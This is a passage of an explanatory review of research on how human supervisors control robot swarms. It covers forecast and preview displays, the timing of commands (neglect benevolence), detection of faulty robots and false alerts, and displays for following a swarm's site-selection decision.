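A better forecast would run the swarm's own rules forward in a simulation. Li, Nam and colleagues used an interface that does this in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*. The operator enters a plan as a list of behaviors and durations, such as flocking east for 12 seconds and then gathering for 5. The map then shows the path each of ten simulated robots would take, colored by behavior. If the paths hit an obstacle or miss the goal, the operator can change the plan and try again.

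All 21 participants had this preview. Eleven of them could also enter only the durations and have an algorithm choose the best behaviors to fill them. They used the algorithm for only a quarter of their sequences, and they did not find significantly shorter paths or finish significantly sooner than the other ten. The algorithm took up to eight seconds to run, and it sometimes sent the swarm toward the goal and into a dead end behind an obstacle. Li and colleagues also suspect that people find it easier to switch behaviors while the swarm is moving than to plan a whole sequence. An accurate preview may therefore be more useful for choosing the next command than for making a long plan.

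### Neglect benevolence

The supervisor also has to decide when to send a command, and sending it as soon as possible is not always best. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues formally defined this property, called neglect benevolence, in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014). *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) presents the definition for a given set of motion rules, command, goal and measure of performance. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state makes performance worse than giving it later.

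If performance means reaching the goal quickly, let T(x, w) be the total time a swarm in state x needs when the operator waits w seconds before giving the command. The total includes the wait. The state is neglect benevolent if:

T(x, w) < T(x, 0) for some w > 0

A swarm exhibits neglect benevolence if there is at least one state in which it performs better when the operator waits before giving a command. Neglect tolerance, by contrast, assumes that performance only falls while the operator is away.

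Nagavalli and colleagues proved that every stable linear time-invariant system has such states. In these systems the rules do not change over time, and the rate of motion is proportional to the distance from where the system will settle. A single drone shows why waiting can help. Suppose its speed in meters per second is always 2% of its remaining distance in meters, and it is flying to a point 500 meters away when the supervisor decides it should stop at 100 meters. If the command takes effect at once, the drone slows from 10 meters per second to 2, keeps slowing as it approaches, and takes about 230 seconds to come within a meter of the new point. If the supervisor waits 11 seconds, the drone reaches the new point on its way to the old one, and the command only has to hold it there.

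If the new point were behind the drone, waiting would add to the distance. The proof shows only that waiting helps in some states, so it doesn't support waiting as a general rule.

Sycara gives two examples in which groups of robots did better with a later command. In the first, the robots were moving into one formation when the goal changed to another. The best time for the new command was 20.6 seconds into the run, and 10.0 seconds was too early. In the second, an immediate command split the swarm, and only four robots reached the goal. When the command was delayed, all of them did.

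The evidence from human operators is less direct. Walker and colleagues found that people facing a delay gave fewer commands and had better-connected swarms. They take this as support for neglect benevolence, because each new heading command brings back random errors that the robots need several rounds of averaging to remove. Longer gaps between commands seem to have let the swarm settle. But the delay also led people to find fewer targets, so the comparison does not show that waiting improved the mission.

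Participants also differed in how they used a second command, which kept the robots between 1.5 and 3 meters apart. Frequent users of this command swept more ground, but their swarms strayed farther from the heading they wanted. Participants who rarely used it gave the robots more time to agree, and 74% of their heading commands ended in agreement. Both groups found about the same number of targets. How long an operator should wait therefore depends partly on whether the mission requires an accurate heading or a swarm that stays together.

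In Nunnally and colleagues' experiment, frequent commands were associated with better connectivity, even though the instructions had warned participants that every command could break up the swarm. Some participants gave many commands and clicked near the middle of the swarm each time, which drew the robots together. The result is tentative because stragglers often broke away and the experiment measured only the largest connected group. Still, it suggests that the type of command matters as much as the time between commands. Operators need to wait a long time after a command that scatters the swarm, but may not need to after one that gathers it.

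### Finding the right moment

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested whether people can learn when to act. Participants watched a swarm move toward one formation and chose when to redirect it to another, aiming for it to reach the second as soon as possible. With practice, they came close to the best time. Li and colleagues, citing this experiment, add that people almost always acted too early. Operators probably feel pressure to act once they learn of a new goal.

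Watching the robots move helps little with this judgment, because robots changing formation move in many directions at once and lack the common motion that makes a flock easy to see. Nagavalli and colleagues found that a display can improve timing by showing the consensus variables, which are the quantities on which the robots are trying to agree. In a formation, for example, each robot can estimate the formation's center by subtracting its assigned offset from its own position. These estimates visibly converge on a single point, although the robots themselves may look disordered until late in the process.

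Nagavalli and colleagues' 2014 paper also proposed having software calculate the best time for a command. Over a slow link, the supervisor would almost certainly need this. Suppose the formation change with a best time of 20.6 seconds had a delay of 10 seconds each way. The operator would have to send the command at 10.6 seconds, when the screen still showed the swarm as it was at 0.6 seconds. The robots on the screen would have barely started to move, so even a well-trained operator could not tell from watching them that it was time to send the command. A countdown based on a good enough forecast could show when to send it.

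### Forecasting the outcome of a mission

Sometimes a supervisor needs to know less about where each drone will be than about whether the mission will finish in time. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) tested a forecast of this second kind with 60 people in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*. Participants had six minutes and £2,000 to deliver 40 parcels with a small fleet of simulated drones, and their only decision was when to add or remove a drone. The cost per second rose steeply with fleet size (£6.20 for seven drones, £11.30 for ten), so adding many drones near the end was an expensive way to catch up.

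The forecast came from a formal model, a mathematical description precise enough for software to calculate the probability of an outcome. The model divided the journey from the depot into regions and the battery charge into five levels, and gave the rate at which a drone passed from one region or level to the next. During the mission, the software simulated the rest of the mission many times from the drones' current positions and charge, and found the time by which the chance of completing every delivery reached 99%. The screen showed this as the estimated completion time, in green, yellow or red depending on how it compared with the six-minute limit. The software repeated the calculation with one more drone and with one fewer, and the buttons for adding and removing drones showed how each change would affect time and cost.

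People completed an average of 39.55 of the 40 deliveries with the forecast and 38.80 without it (p = 0.008). Of the 60 people, 46 finished all 40 with the forecast and 29 did without it. People also took less time with the forecast, 314 seconds instead of 329 (p = 0.022).

In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (2025), Abioye, Hunt and colleagues added two experiments with 60 new participants each, bringing the total to 180. They tested whether the forecast had to be accurate. A dummy version looked the same, but its completion time was the current time plus a random 200 to 400 seconds.

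| Experiment | Forecast | Finished all 40 deliveries | Average time | Average drones | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29 of 60 | 329 s | 5.79 | £52.85 |
| 1 | Real | 46 of 60 | 314 s | 6.10 | £52.83 |
| 2A | None | 25 of 60 | 333 s | 5.57 | £51.46 |
| 2A | Random | 46 of 60 | 302 s | 6.45 | £54.40 |
| 2B | Random | 49 of 60 | 297 s | 6.68 | £55.47 |
| 2B | Real | 46 of 60 | 313 s | 6.29 | £53.51 |

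The random forecast helped people finish at least as often as the real one did, and its formula suggests why. It always put completion at least 200 seconds away, so from 160 seconds into the mission it always predicted that people would miss the six-minute limit. People who believed it had a reason to add drones, and more drones meant faster deliveries. The higher completion rate in the first experiment is therefore weak evidence that people benefited from accurate information, because a false alarm had the same effect.

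Forecast accuracy affected cost. In the direct comparison, people with the real forecast used fewer drones (p = 0.049) and spent about £2 less per delivery (p = 0.034). This is the fairest of the three comparisons because both versions showed the cost of adding or removing a drone, which the screen without a forecast did not. The saving was only about 4%, but it could matter more to a rescue service that needs its spare drones elsewhere.

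Workload ratings did not differ significantly in any of the three experiments. In the first, they averaged 4.77 with the forecast and 4.74 without it. Abioye and colleagues also call the workloads equivalent, meaning that any difference is smaller than 0.5 points. The interval they print for the difference, −0.32 to −0.281, cannot be right because it excludes the difference they observed. Recalculating from their averages and standard deviations, and treating the two sets of ratings as independent, gives a 90% interval of about −0.43 to 0.49, which is just within their limit. The same calculation for the other two experiments gives intervals that extend beyond the limit, so the claim is reasonable for the first experiment but unproven for the others.

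These forecasts were also easier to make than forecasts for a swarm in the strict sense, where each drone follows local rules. The fleet had at most ten drones, a central program assigned each free drone to the nearest delivery, communication was perfect, and no drone failed. With 200 drones following local rules over a poor link, the model would start from incomplete data and would also have to simulate how the drones interact.

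### Showing how uncertain a forecast is

The completion time in these experiments was a cautious estimate, since 99% of the simulated missions would be over by then. A supervisor who reads it as the most likely time could add drones to a mission that would probably have finished early. Abioye and colleagues showed a time rather than a probability of success because they thought participants might find a probability hard to interpret. They suggest adding a confidence level in later versions, either as low, medium or high, or as a percentage.

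A percentage beside a time could confuse people too. "5:50, confidence 75%" might mean that the mission has a 75% chance of finishing by 5:50, or that the model is right three times out of four. It would be clearer to show two finishing times with the likelihood of each, for example "even chance of finishing by 5:10, almost certain by 5:50". Nobody in these experiments saw a forecast with its uncertainty, so this suggestion still needs testing.

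Uncertainty about position is harder to draw. The control station could simulate the swarm 100 times from the last reports, with different random errors each time, and shade the area where the swarm's center usually ends up. If the drones pass to the left of a hospital in half of the runs and to the right in the other half, the display should draw both routes and show how often each one occurred, because the average path would go straight through the building.

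Drawing a circle of uncertainty around each of the 200 drones would not work well either, because the circles would overlap in much the same way whether the swarm was likely to stay together or split in two. The display needs a separate line of text for the chance of a split, such as "splits in 30 of 100 runs".

Repeated simulation covers only the uncertainty that the designers put into the model. Abioye and colleagues left out drone failures to spare participants the stress of unexpected losses, and a range from such a model would be too narrow for real drones. The station can check for this by comparing its past forecasts with later reports. For example, it could show the supervisor that the swarm's center was within 30 meters of its predicted position in 45 of the last 50 forecasts. This measure of accuracy is valid even if the model is wrong. The station should keep separate records for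 steady flight and for the first seconds after a command, because accurate forecasts in steady flight are only weak evidence that the model predicts turns well.

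## How can a supervisor find the faulty or stuck robots in a swarm?

A swarm tolerates losses, so most failures need no action from the supervisor. If three of the 200 drones crash, the swarm covers slightly less ground. But a robot that fails only partly can do more harm than one that drops out. According to *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2025), such a robot can disrupt the whole swarm if it still communicates and influences the others. *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection* (Cui, 2026) builds on Bjerknes and Winfield's finding that swarms with partial faults become less reliable as they grow.

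*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. Suppose m of a swarm's N robots are faulty, and performance changes from P₀ without faults to P₁ with them. The swarm counts as robust if:

(P₁ − P₀)/P₀ + m/N > 0

If 10 of the 200 drones are faulty and the swarm searches 4% less ground per minute, adding the change in performance to the faulty share of the swarm gives −0.04 + 0.05 = 0.01, so the swarm has lost no more than those ten drones' share of the work. If it searches 20% less ground, the sum is −0.15, and the faulty drones are probably impairing healthy ones. A second measure compares the faulty swarm with a smaller swarm of healthy robots. If the 190 healthy drones would search faster without the ten faulty ones, the supervisor should find and remove those ten.

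### Kinds of failure

| Failure | Example in the town | What reveals it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead robot | A drone crashes and stops transmitting | Silence | A gap in the search |
| Stuck robot | A drone hangs in a power line but still transmits | Its position doesn't change | It holds back neighbors that try to stay close |
| Bad sensor | A heat camera detects survivors everywhere | Its readings disagree with its neighbors' | It draws other drones to the wrong place |
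| Failing swarm of working robots | The drones choose a poor base | The group's result | The mission fails |

Crandall, Anderson and colleagues simulated the last kind in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (2017). In their simulations, 100 robots chose a new base in ten environments, with 30 trials in each. In two environments, about 70% of the robots committed to a worse site, and fewer than 10% to the best one. An adequate site lay near the starting point, while the best sites were farther away, near traps and obstacles. Traps also caught up to 40% of the robots, depending on the environment. Searching for robots that behave oddly would not have revealed the poor choice, because most of the robots made it.

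A robot that fails and recovers is harder to detect than one that stays broken. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) notes that swarms still lack methods for detecting and repairing these intermittent faults. Gradual wear, such as dust building up in a motor, has no clear starting point. In O'Keeffe's simulations, swarms collected the most when robots went for maintenance at 70% to 80% of full condition. Earlier visits interrupted the work too often, and below 30% some robots could no longer get back to base.

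### Ways to detect a deviant robot

The simplest method is to check that each robot is still sending a regular signal. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes a system by Christensen and colleagues in which robots flash lights in sync and can detect when a neighbor stops. Radio messages can serve the same purpose. If a robot's messages stop reaching the control room, the robot may have failed or its link to the control room may be bad. If its neighbors still receive its messages, the link is probably at fault.

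If a faulty robot keeps transmitting, its neighbors can still detect the fault by comparing its behavior with a model of correct behavior. In Millard's method, each robot simulates a neighbor's control program and checks whether the neighbor moves as predicted. This requires knowing in advance what correct behavior looks like, which is difficult when the swarm adapts to its surroundings.

Robots can instead compare themselves with one another. *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* (Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a robot checks its measurements of itself against a neighbor's, and the two consult a third robot if they disagree. In a demonstration for *LLM2Swarm* (2024), one robot reported nothing but weeds, and simulated robots running language models noticed because its readings differed from theirs. Such comparisons need no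 model of normal behavior, but they usually assume that most robots are healthy.

A third approach learns the difference between faulty and healthy behavior from data. Lee, Milner and Hauert developed a way for robots to extract the measurements that best separate the two. Carminati and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated robots labeled as faulty or healthy.

### One detector, step by step

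Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, combined comparison between neighbors with a model of the immune system. Their detector repeats a ten-second cycle:

1. Each robot watches the neighbors within one meter and describes each by six yes-or-no features. Two record whether the neighbor has usually had another robot within 15 centimeters, or between 15 and 30. One records whether it has moved, and another whether it turns while moving. The last two record whether it does so with other robots nearby and with none nearby.
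2. The robots exchange these descriptions and settle each feature by majority vote.
3. Each robot counts how many neighbors fit each description and feeds the counts into the immune model. The model contains simulated cells that attack and cells that suppress attacks. A common description favors the suppressing cells, and the robot treats it as normal. A rare one favors the attacking cells, and the robot treats it as abnormal.
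4. This classification runs ten times a second. After nine seconds, a robot judges a neighbor abnormal if most of the last 90 results were abnormal.
5. In the final second, the robots share their judgments. Once a robot has more than five votes on a neighbor, it takes the majority result as the swarm's verdict and passes it on.

The swarm could send these verdicts to its supervisor using one bit per drone. For 200 drones, that is 200 bits, less than 2% of a full update.

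Tarapore and colleagues tested the detector on 20 simulated wheeled robots, one of them faulty. For five of seven types of fault, the swarm correctly identified the faulty robot 89% of the time on average. The figure fell to 55% when the robot's front proximity sensors detected nothing, and to 32% when the robot mismeasured the distance and direction of other robots. These averages cover four behaviors: gathering, dispersing, flocking and moving to a beacon. With no faulty robots, the swarm correctly treated its members as normal 97% to 99% of the time.

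In many of the misses, healthy neighbors moved out of the way of a robot that could not see them, so it behaved much like the rest. In others, the robot was not using the broken sensor. While the swarm searched for and carried resources, it detected the distance-and-direction fault only 1% of the time. A drone with a broken heat camera could also look normal all the way to the search area, so it would need to test the camera itself before launch.

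The clearest false alarms involved robots that took 40 to 120 seconds to find the flock, when the others had joined within 30. These robots behaved unusually but were not faulty. The detector might also flag two drones that the supervisor had sent to inspect the dam, unless the software had a record of the order.

Carminati and colleagues repeated the single-fault tests with their own classifiers. Those using the same yes-or-no features did better in 17 of 28 combinations of fault and behavior, and those using measurements such as exact distances did better in 20. An exact distance distinguishes a robot touching its neighbor from one keeping a safe distance, but the 15-centimeter feature has the same value for both. Average performance changed little as the share of faulty robots rose from 10% to 90%, except in one behavior. The classifiers had been trained beforehand to recognize faults,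 so they did not need most of the robots to be healthy.

A healthy majority did matter for O'Keeffe's detector of gradual wear, which was also inspired by the immune system. It looks for patterns of movement and power use that a robot keeps repeating but its neighbors do not. In simulated swarms of ten with one robot wearing out, different versions flagged worn motors for a median of 64% to 86% of the time the motors were below the 75% condition limit. The median false-alarm rate was zero, but the first alert typically came after the motor had fallen to between 40% and 60% condition. When six or more robots wore out together, false alarms increased because a healthy robot could then behave differently from most of its neighbors.

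The same detector can suggest which motors to repair. In 79% of its alerts, it correctly identified whether the left motor, the right motor or both were worn. However, both motors were worn in 75% of the alerts, so always reporting "both" would have been nearly as accurate.

### Faulty robots and the neighbors they impair

A faulty robot can make healthy neighbors look faulty too. If one drone keeps swerving, those around it have to swerve as well. Cui proposes that each robot keep two scores, which he calls internal and external stress. Internal stress rises as the robot's own performance falls, and external stress rises with the signals it receives from struggling neighbors. The robot then computes:

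ratio = internal stress / (internal stress + external stress)

A robot with a ratio near 1 is probably the source of the trouble, and one with a ratio near 0 is probably only affected by it. Cui compared this method with two simpler ones on 120 simulated robots, a quarter of which were faulty. All three methods isolated suspect robots automatically.

| Method | Isolated robots that were faulty | Time to detection | Average task performance |
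|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | – | – | 13.0% |
| Neighbors vote | 27.8% | 6.3 s | 1.8% |
| Robot checks its own performance | 31.9% | 6.6 s | 21.3% |
| Stress ratio | 89.5% | 1.8 s | 72.0% |

Voting was barely better than picking robots at random, which would have been right 25% of the time. Voting isolated so many healthy robots that the swarm performed worse than it did with no fault detection. A supervisor who recalled every flagged robot could hurt the swarm's performance in a similar way.

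The size of the advantage depends on Cui's assumptions. The voting rule was much simpler than Tarapore's detector, and each robot had an exact measure of its own performance. Faulty robots also began to fail about a second before they harmed others. In a test with 60 robots, removing this delay cut the share of isolated robots that were faulty from 95% to 57%.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Faults are usually much rarer than in Cui's simulation. Suppose 2 of the 200 drones are faulty, and a detector flags 95% of faulty drones and 5% of healthy ones. The expected numbers of alerts are:

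correct: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9

false: 0.05 × 198 = 9.9

The supervisor gets about 12 alerts, of which only about 2 (16%) are correct, even though the detector classifies 95% of drones correctly. This is the base-rate problem. When faults are rare, even a small error rate among the many healthy drones produces more false alerts than correct ones.

The number of alerts is weak evidence of whether anything is wrong. If all 200 drones were healthy, the supervisor would still get about ten alerts, and that number would often be three higher or lower by chance.

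Reducing false alarms would improve the alerts far more than catching more faults. Cutting false alarms from 5% of healthy drones to 1% would raise the share of correct alerts from 16% to 49%, while a detector that never missed a faulty drone would raise it only to 17%. Tarapore's detector had a false-alarm rate between 1% and 3%, so in a swarm of 200 it would flag two to six healthy drones at any moment.

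### Ranking, grouping and delaying alerts

If the supervisor needs ten seconds to inspect each drone, 12 alerts take two minutes. A ranked list could put the two real faults near the top if the detector reports how strong its evidence is. The ranking should also reflect the possible harm. A drone that may be sending false survivor reports to 30 neighbors should rank above one that has probably crashed at the edge of the search area. The list should label every drone on it "suspect" instead of "faulty", and could show that about one alert in six has been right.

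Delaying an alert until a second check confirms it would remove many false alarms. If the errors in the two checks were independent, 1.8 correct alerts and 0.5 false ones would remain, so 78% of the remaining alerts would be correct. Real errors are less independent, since a drone that is late to join the flock will look odd on both checks. Still, O'Keeffe found that in a version of his detector with many false alarms, correct alerts tended to last longer than false ones.

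Cui reports a delay of about 51 seconds for Tarapore's method, long enough for a drone at 10 meters a second to fly half a kilometer. Tarapore and colleagues suggest a longer observation period when responding to an alert takes a lot of resources, and a shorter one when a fault could be catastrophic. The drone swarm could immediately stop relying on a suspect sensor, which is easy to reverse, but wait for confirmation before asking the supervisor to recall the drone. Robots may be able to handle some sensor problems without the supervisor. Chin and Pinciroli (2024) developed a method for robots to recalibrate their estimates of their own sensors' accuracy as the sensors deteriorate.

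Grouping alerts by location helps because alerts that are close together often share a cause. "Twelve drones stopped near the bridge" is more useful than 12 separate warnings, and it suggests a trap, a radio shadow or one faulty drone impairing the rest. Independent false alarms would usually be scattered across the swarm, so a tight cluster is evidence of a real problem. In Crandall's simulations, a map of where robots disappeared could have revealed the traps.

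These recommendations follow from the arithmetic and from how the detectors behave. None of these experiments gave a swarm supervisor ranked, grouped or delayed alerts.

### How well people notice degradation unaided

Supervisors can't safely rely on their own eyes to find faulty robots. *Detecting Swarm Degradation* (Capiola, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2021 experiment by Capiola, Lyons and others that tested whether people can tell when a simulated flock has degraded, and by how much. A flock degraded when robots broke away from the group's consensus. In both experiments, people were poor at detecting degradation and at estimating its extent. One possible reason is that a flock can keep moving smoothly around a few robots that no longer follow it.

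Capiola and colleagues also found that the clusters the simulated robots formed correlated with the swarm's reliability. A display could therefore outline or count the clusters, but the analysis needs further work before it can run during a mission. The correlation also doesn't show that seeing the clusters would help people judge degradation.

Bullock, Noyes and colleagues (2023) set a harder task in *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*. In a simulated search and rescue mission, people had to detect degraded behavior and decide whether faulty or malicious robots were causing it. The answer could determine whether a supervisor sends a drone for repair or stops trusting its messages. Accuracy depended on the type of degradation. People who interacted more with the swarm were not significantly more accurate, so giving supervisors more ways to probe the drones may not be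 enough. Bullock and colleagues expect operators to need specific training.

A supervisor can be told that something has gone wrong and still not know how serious it is. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021), 23 people each completed six three-minute missions with 256 simulated robots searching for targets. One minute into each mission, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded, and a panel beside the map announced it. Participants could then change the swarm's heading once. On average they did so after 33 seconds when 5% of the robots had degraded and after 14 seconds when half had, but response times varied so widely that the effect of degradation was not significant. Ratings of the swarm's trustworthiness did not differ significantly either.

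Everyone in Hamdan and colleagues' experiment saw the announcement, so we can't tell from the results whether it helped. They also acknowledge that their sample was too small because the pandemic cut recruitment short. In an earlier study by Capiola and colleagues, people who watched recordings were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its robots were degraded.

### Does highlighting suspect robots help?

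No published experiment appears to have compared a swarm display that highlights suspect robots with the same display without highlighting. Wattearachchi and colleagues colored trapped and deactivated robots differently, but all their participants saw the colors. The closest work with experts is *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems' Worldviews* (2020), in which 12 researchers and operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a viewer to find out which robots were out of sync and why. The scenarios, which included one isolated robot and a network split in two, all used the viewer and involved a cooperating team of robots, not a large swarm.

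Such a test could use the task from *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), in which 50 people watched videos of simulated drones, judged whether a fault had occurred and picked out the faulty drones. Researchers could show the same videos with and without highlighting. They would also need to include realistic false alarms. One red dot among 199 blue ones is easy to find, but a supervisor who sees 12 red dots, ten of them false alarms, could learn to ignore red.

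## How can a supervisor follow a decision the swarm is making?

A swarm can make a poor choice even when all its robots work, as Crandall's simulated robots did when they looked for a new base. To catch a poor choice in time, a supervisor has to follow the decision as it forms. Researchers call a choice like that of a base a best-of-n decision, because the swarm has to find n options and settle on the best. Many of the algorithms for making these decisions imitate honeybees looking for a nest.

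### How the choice forms

When part of a honeybee colony leaves the hive, it waits on a nearby branch while scouts search the area. A scout that finds a possible nest inspects it, flies back and dances to recruit other bees, which inspect it too. Once enough scouts (a quorum) support one site, the colony commits to it and flies there.

Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, adapted an algorithm of this kind for simulated drones that meet and exchange messages at a hub. Each drone is in one of four main states:

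1. An uncommitted drone explores, or waits at the hub where others can recruit it.
2. A favoring drone supports one site. It flies out from time to time to reassess the site, and recruits for it at the hub. Messages from supporters of rival sites can make it uncommitted again.
3. A committed drone has detected a quorum, or has met another committed drone. It stays at the hub and commits the drones it meets.
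4. An executing drone flies to the chosen site, which becomes the new hub.

In the simpler version of the algorithm, an uncommitted drone at the hub joins the supporters of site i with this probability:

vᵢ × Nᵢ / N

Here vᵢ is the site's value between 0 and 1, Nᵢ is its number of supporters, and N is the size of the swarm. Suppose the rescue drones rate the market square at 0.7 and the school at 1.0, and the square has 50 supporters to the school's 20. The probability is 0.175 for the square and 0.1 for the school, so the worse site gains supporters faster because it is closer and started gaining them earlier.

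Cody and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. Drones returning from nearby sites must wait before recruiting, and supporters of distant sites recruit more often, in proportion to the distance. If the square is 150 meters away and the school 350, the school's probability rises by a factor of 350/150, to 0.233, and its supporters now recruit faster than the square's.

A favoring drone commits when the last 15 messages it received all came from other favoring drones that support the same site. No drone counts a site's supporters. If 90% of these messages name one site, the chance that 15 in a row name it is 21%. If two sites share the messages equally, the chance is about 1 in 33,000 for each site. The 30% quorum that a display shows is therefore an estimate of when the swarm will commit, and a swarm divided between two sites may take much longer.

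### Why positions do not reveal the choice

Most of this process takes place at the hub, where committed and uncommitted drones can hover side by side. The swarm's center, spread and average heading may hardly change while support for the market square grows from 20 drones to 59, so spatial summaries cannot show how close the swarm is to a decision.

Watching where drones fly helps only a little, because a drone flying to the square may be exploring it or may already support it. Counting the drones on each route would also mislead. At the simulated speed of 60 kilometers an hour, a round trip takes 42 seconds to the school and 18 seconds to the square, so supporters of the school spend more time in the air and the school can seem to have more support than it does. The swarm's movement shows the choice clearly only when all the drones leave for the new site, after the decision is over.

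### Two displays of the same decision

Roundtree and colleagues compared two displays that add the missing information, using their simulation of one person with four swarms of 200 drones. Each swarm had to find the most valuable target within 500 meters, move its hub there, and then repeat this from the new hub. Both displays showed the hubs and discovered targets on a map, and right-clicking on a hub or target opened a window with exact numbers.

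The individual display showed each of the 800 drones. Uncommitted drones were yellow, favoring drones green, and committed or executing drones blue. A drone's color did not show which target it supported, so the viewer had to work this out from streams of green drones between a hub and a target. Each target was a green box, and more valuable targets were a brighter green.

The abstract display in *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams* (Cody, 2018) showed each swarm as a box, without drawing individual drones. The box had four quadrants marked U, F, C and X, for uncommitted, favoring, committed and executing. The more drones were in a state, the whiter its quadrant. The upper half of each target was green to show value, and the lower half was blue to show support. A target got a blue outline when its support passed 30%, and the outline turned green when the swarm began to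 move.

On both displays, a swarm committed to a target at the 30% quorum and moved once support reached 50%, or 100 drones. The supervisor had three commands:

| Command | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Ten uncommitted drones start to favor the target | The target is within the swarm's range |
| Abandon | Supporters become uncommitted, and the swarm ignores the target | Drones have already assessed the target |
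| Decide | The swarm stops comparing targets and moves to this one | At least 30% of the swarm supports it |

Suppose 42 of the 200 drones favor a target that the supervisor also wants. Two "investigate" commands, each adding 10 drones, would raise the target's support to 62, above the quorum of 60. The supervisor can then use "decide" or let the swarm commit by itself. This assumes that all 42 drones continue to favor the target and that 20 uncommitted drones are available at the hub, the only place where drones receive commands. Recruitment also continues while the supervisor issues commands, so one command may be enough.

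The abstract display shows 42, 52 and 62 supporters as three similar shades of blue, and only the last has an outline. A supervisor has to open the window to find out how many more commands are needed.

### Results with 56 people

Twenty-eight people used each display. About once a minute, the researchers tested their situation awareness with a question, such as "What collectives are investigating Target 3?" for perception or "Will support for Target 1 decrease?" for projection. In hard decisions, the best targets were far from the hub. The results below are for the algorithm that corrects for distance.

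| | Every drone | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Perception questions answered correctly | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| Projection questions answered correctly | 65.5% | 89.9% |
| Best target chosen, all decisions | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Best target chosen, hard decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% |
| Average value of the chosen target | 90.29 | 92.05 |
| Time per decision | 4.32 min | 3.97 min |
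| Overall workload | 62.1 | 57.1 |
| Screen area covered just before a question | 30.2% | 31.4% |

People with the abstract display answered significantly more questions correctly at all three levels. They also chose the best target significantly more often and decided faster, but the targets they chose were not significantly more valuable. People who missed the best target usually got one that was nearly as good, so choosing the best target 13 percentage points more often added less than two points of value. For the rescue drones, this gain would hardly matter if the second-best base were almost as good, but it could matter a great deal if that base were about to flood.

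Overall workload was lower with the abstract display, but only the mental demand and performance scores differed significantly. Mental demand was higher with the abstract display. Performance scores averaged 5.1 with the abstract display and 10.7 with the individual one. Roundtree and colleagues interpreted the higher score as better, but on the standard version of this questionnaire, a high performance score means people felt they had done badly. If the researchers used that version, people with the abstract display felt more successful, which fits their results.

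The abstract display also had slightly more clutter, measured only by the screen area covered, because people kept more windows open. Two target windows cover more area than all 800 drones, but 800 moving dots may be more distracting than two still windows.

### How much of the difference comes from the display

Participants at Oregon State University used the individual display, and those at Vanderbilt University used the abstract one. Participants were not randomly assigned to a display, and the two sites used different software and screens.

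The groups also had different amounts of practice. According to Roundtree and colleagues' companion analysis, everyone at Oregon State began with the distance-correcting algorithm. At Vanderbilt, half of the participants had already completed a 20-minute trial with the simpler algorithm. But the Vanderbilt group rated themselves lower at video games and scored slightly lower on a spatial reasoning test, so they had no obvious advantage in skill.

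The tests for success and decision time treat 672 decisions as independent, although each person made 12. This overstates the evidence, especially for decision time, where the p-values were 0.03 and 0.04. The awareness tests don't have this problem because they compare 56 people. The gap in overall awareness is also large, at 25 percentage points, so the abstract display probably helped, but an experiment with random assignment could find a much smaller effect.

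Without a human, the same algorithm chose the best target in about 74% of decisions. People raised this to 88.4% with the abstract display but only to 75.0% with the individual display, where their main contribution was to save about half a minute per decision.

Roundtree and colleagues report that each display gave a highly significant improvement in success over the unaided swarm. For the individual display, this result mostly reflects how they scored the decisions. Each human decision scored 0 or 100, while each simulated score was an average over repeated runs, typically around 70. The test compares ranks, so the three quarters of human decisions that scored 100 ranked near the top, even though the human and simulated averages were almost equal.

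### The algorithm matters too

Cody and colleagues tested the value-only and distance-correcting algorithms with the abstract display and the same 28 people at Vanderbilt. They also tested a manual version in which the drones found and assessed targets but did not recruit one another, so the person had to build up support and make every decision.

| Algorithm | Person involved | Correct, all decisions | Correct, hard decisions | Time per decision |
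|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | No | 52.1% | 6.8% | 2.46 min |
| Value only | Yes | 78.6% | 56.3% | 3.01 min |
| Corrected for distance | No | 74.6% | 64.0% | 4.79 min |
| Corrected for distance | Yes | 88.4% | 81.4% | 3.97 min |
| Manual | Yes | 92.9% | 88.5% | 5.32 min |

On hard decisions, the value-only swarm often rushed to a poor site nearby even after finding the best one. People improved its success rate eightfold, partly by slowing it down. But with their help it still did worse than the distance-correcting swarm did alone, so a good display and an attentive person did not fully make up for a biased algorithm.

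People also had to work harder to correct the value-only swarm. On average, each person abandoned targets that had at least 10% support 4.8 times with this swarm, compared with 2.2 times with the distance-correcting swarm. On hard decisions, the value-only swarm succeeded more often when people gave more commands (a correlation of 0.58). Cody and colleagues found no such relationship with the distance-correcting swarm, so its success depended less on what the person did.

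People succeeded most often with the manual version, though not significantly more often than with the distance-correcting swarm. The manual version needed twice as many commands a minute, but people reported less mental demand and time pressure. Cody and colleagues suggest that the other algorithms put people under pressure to act before the swarm decided by itself. But everyone used the manual version last, so practice may explain part of both results.

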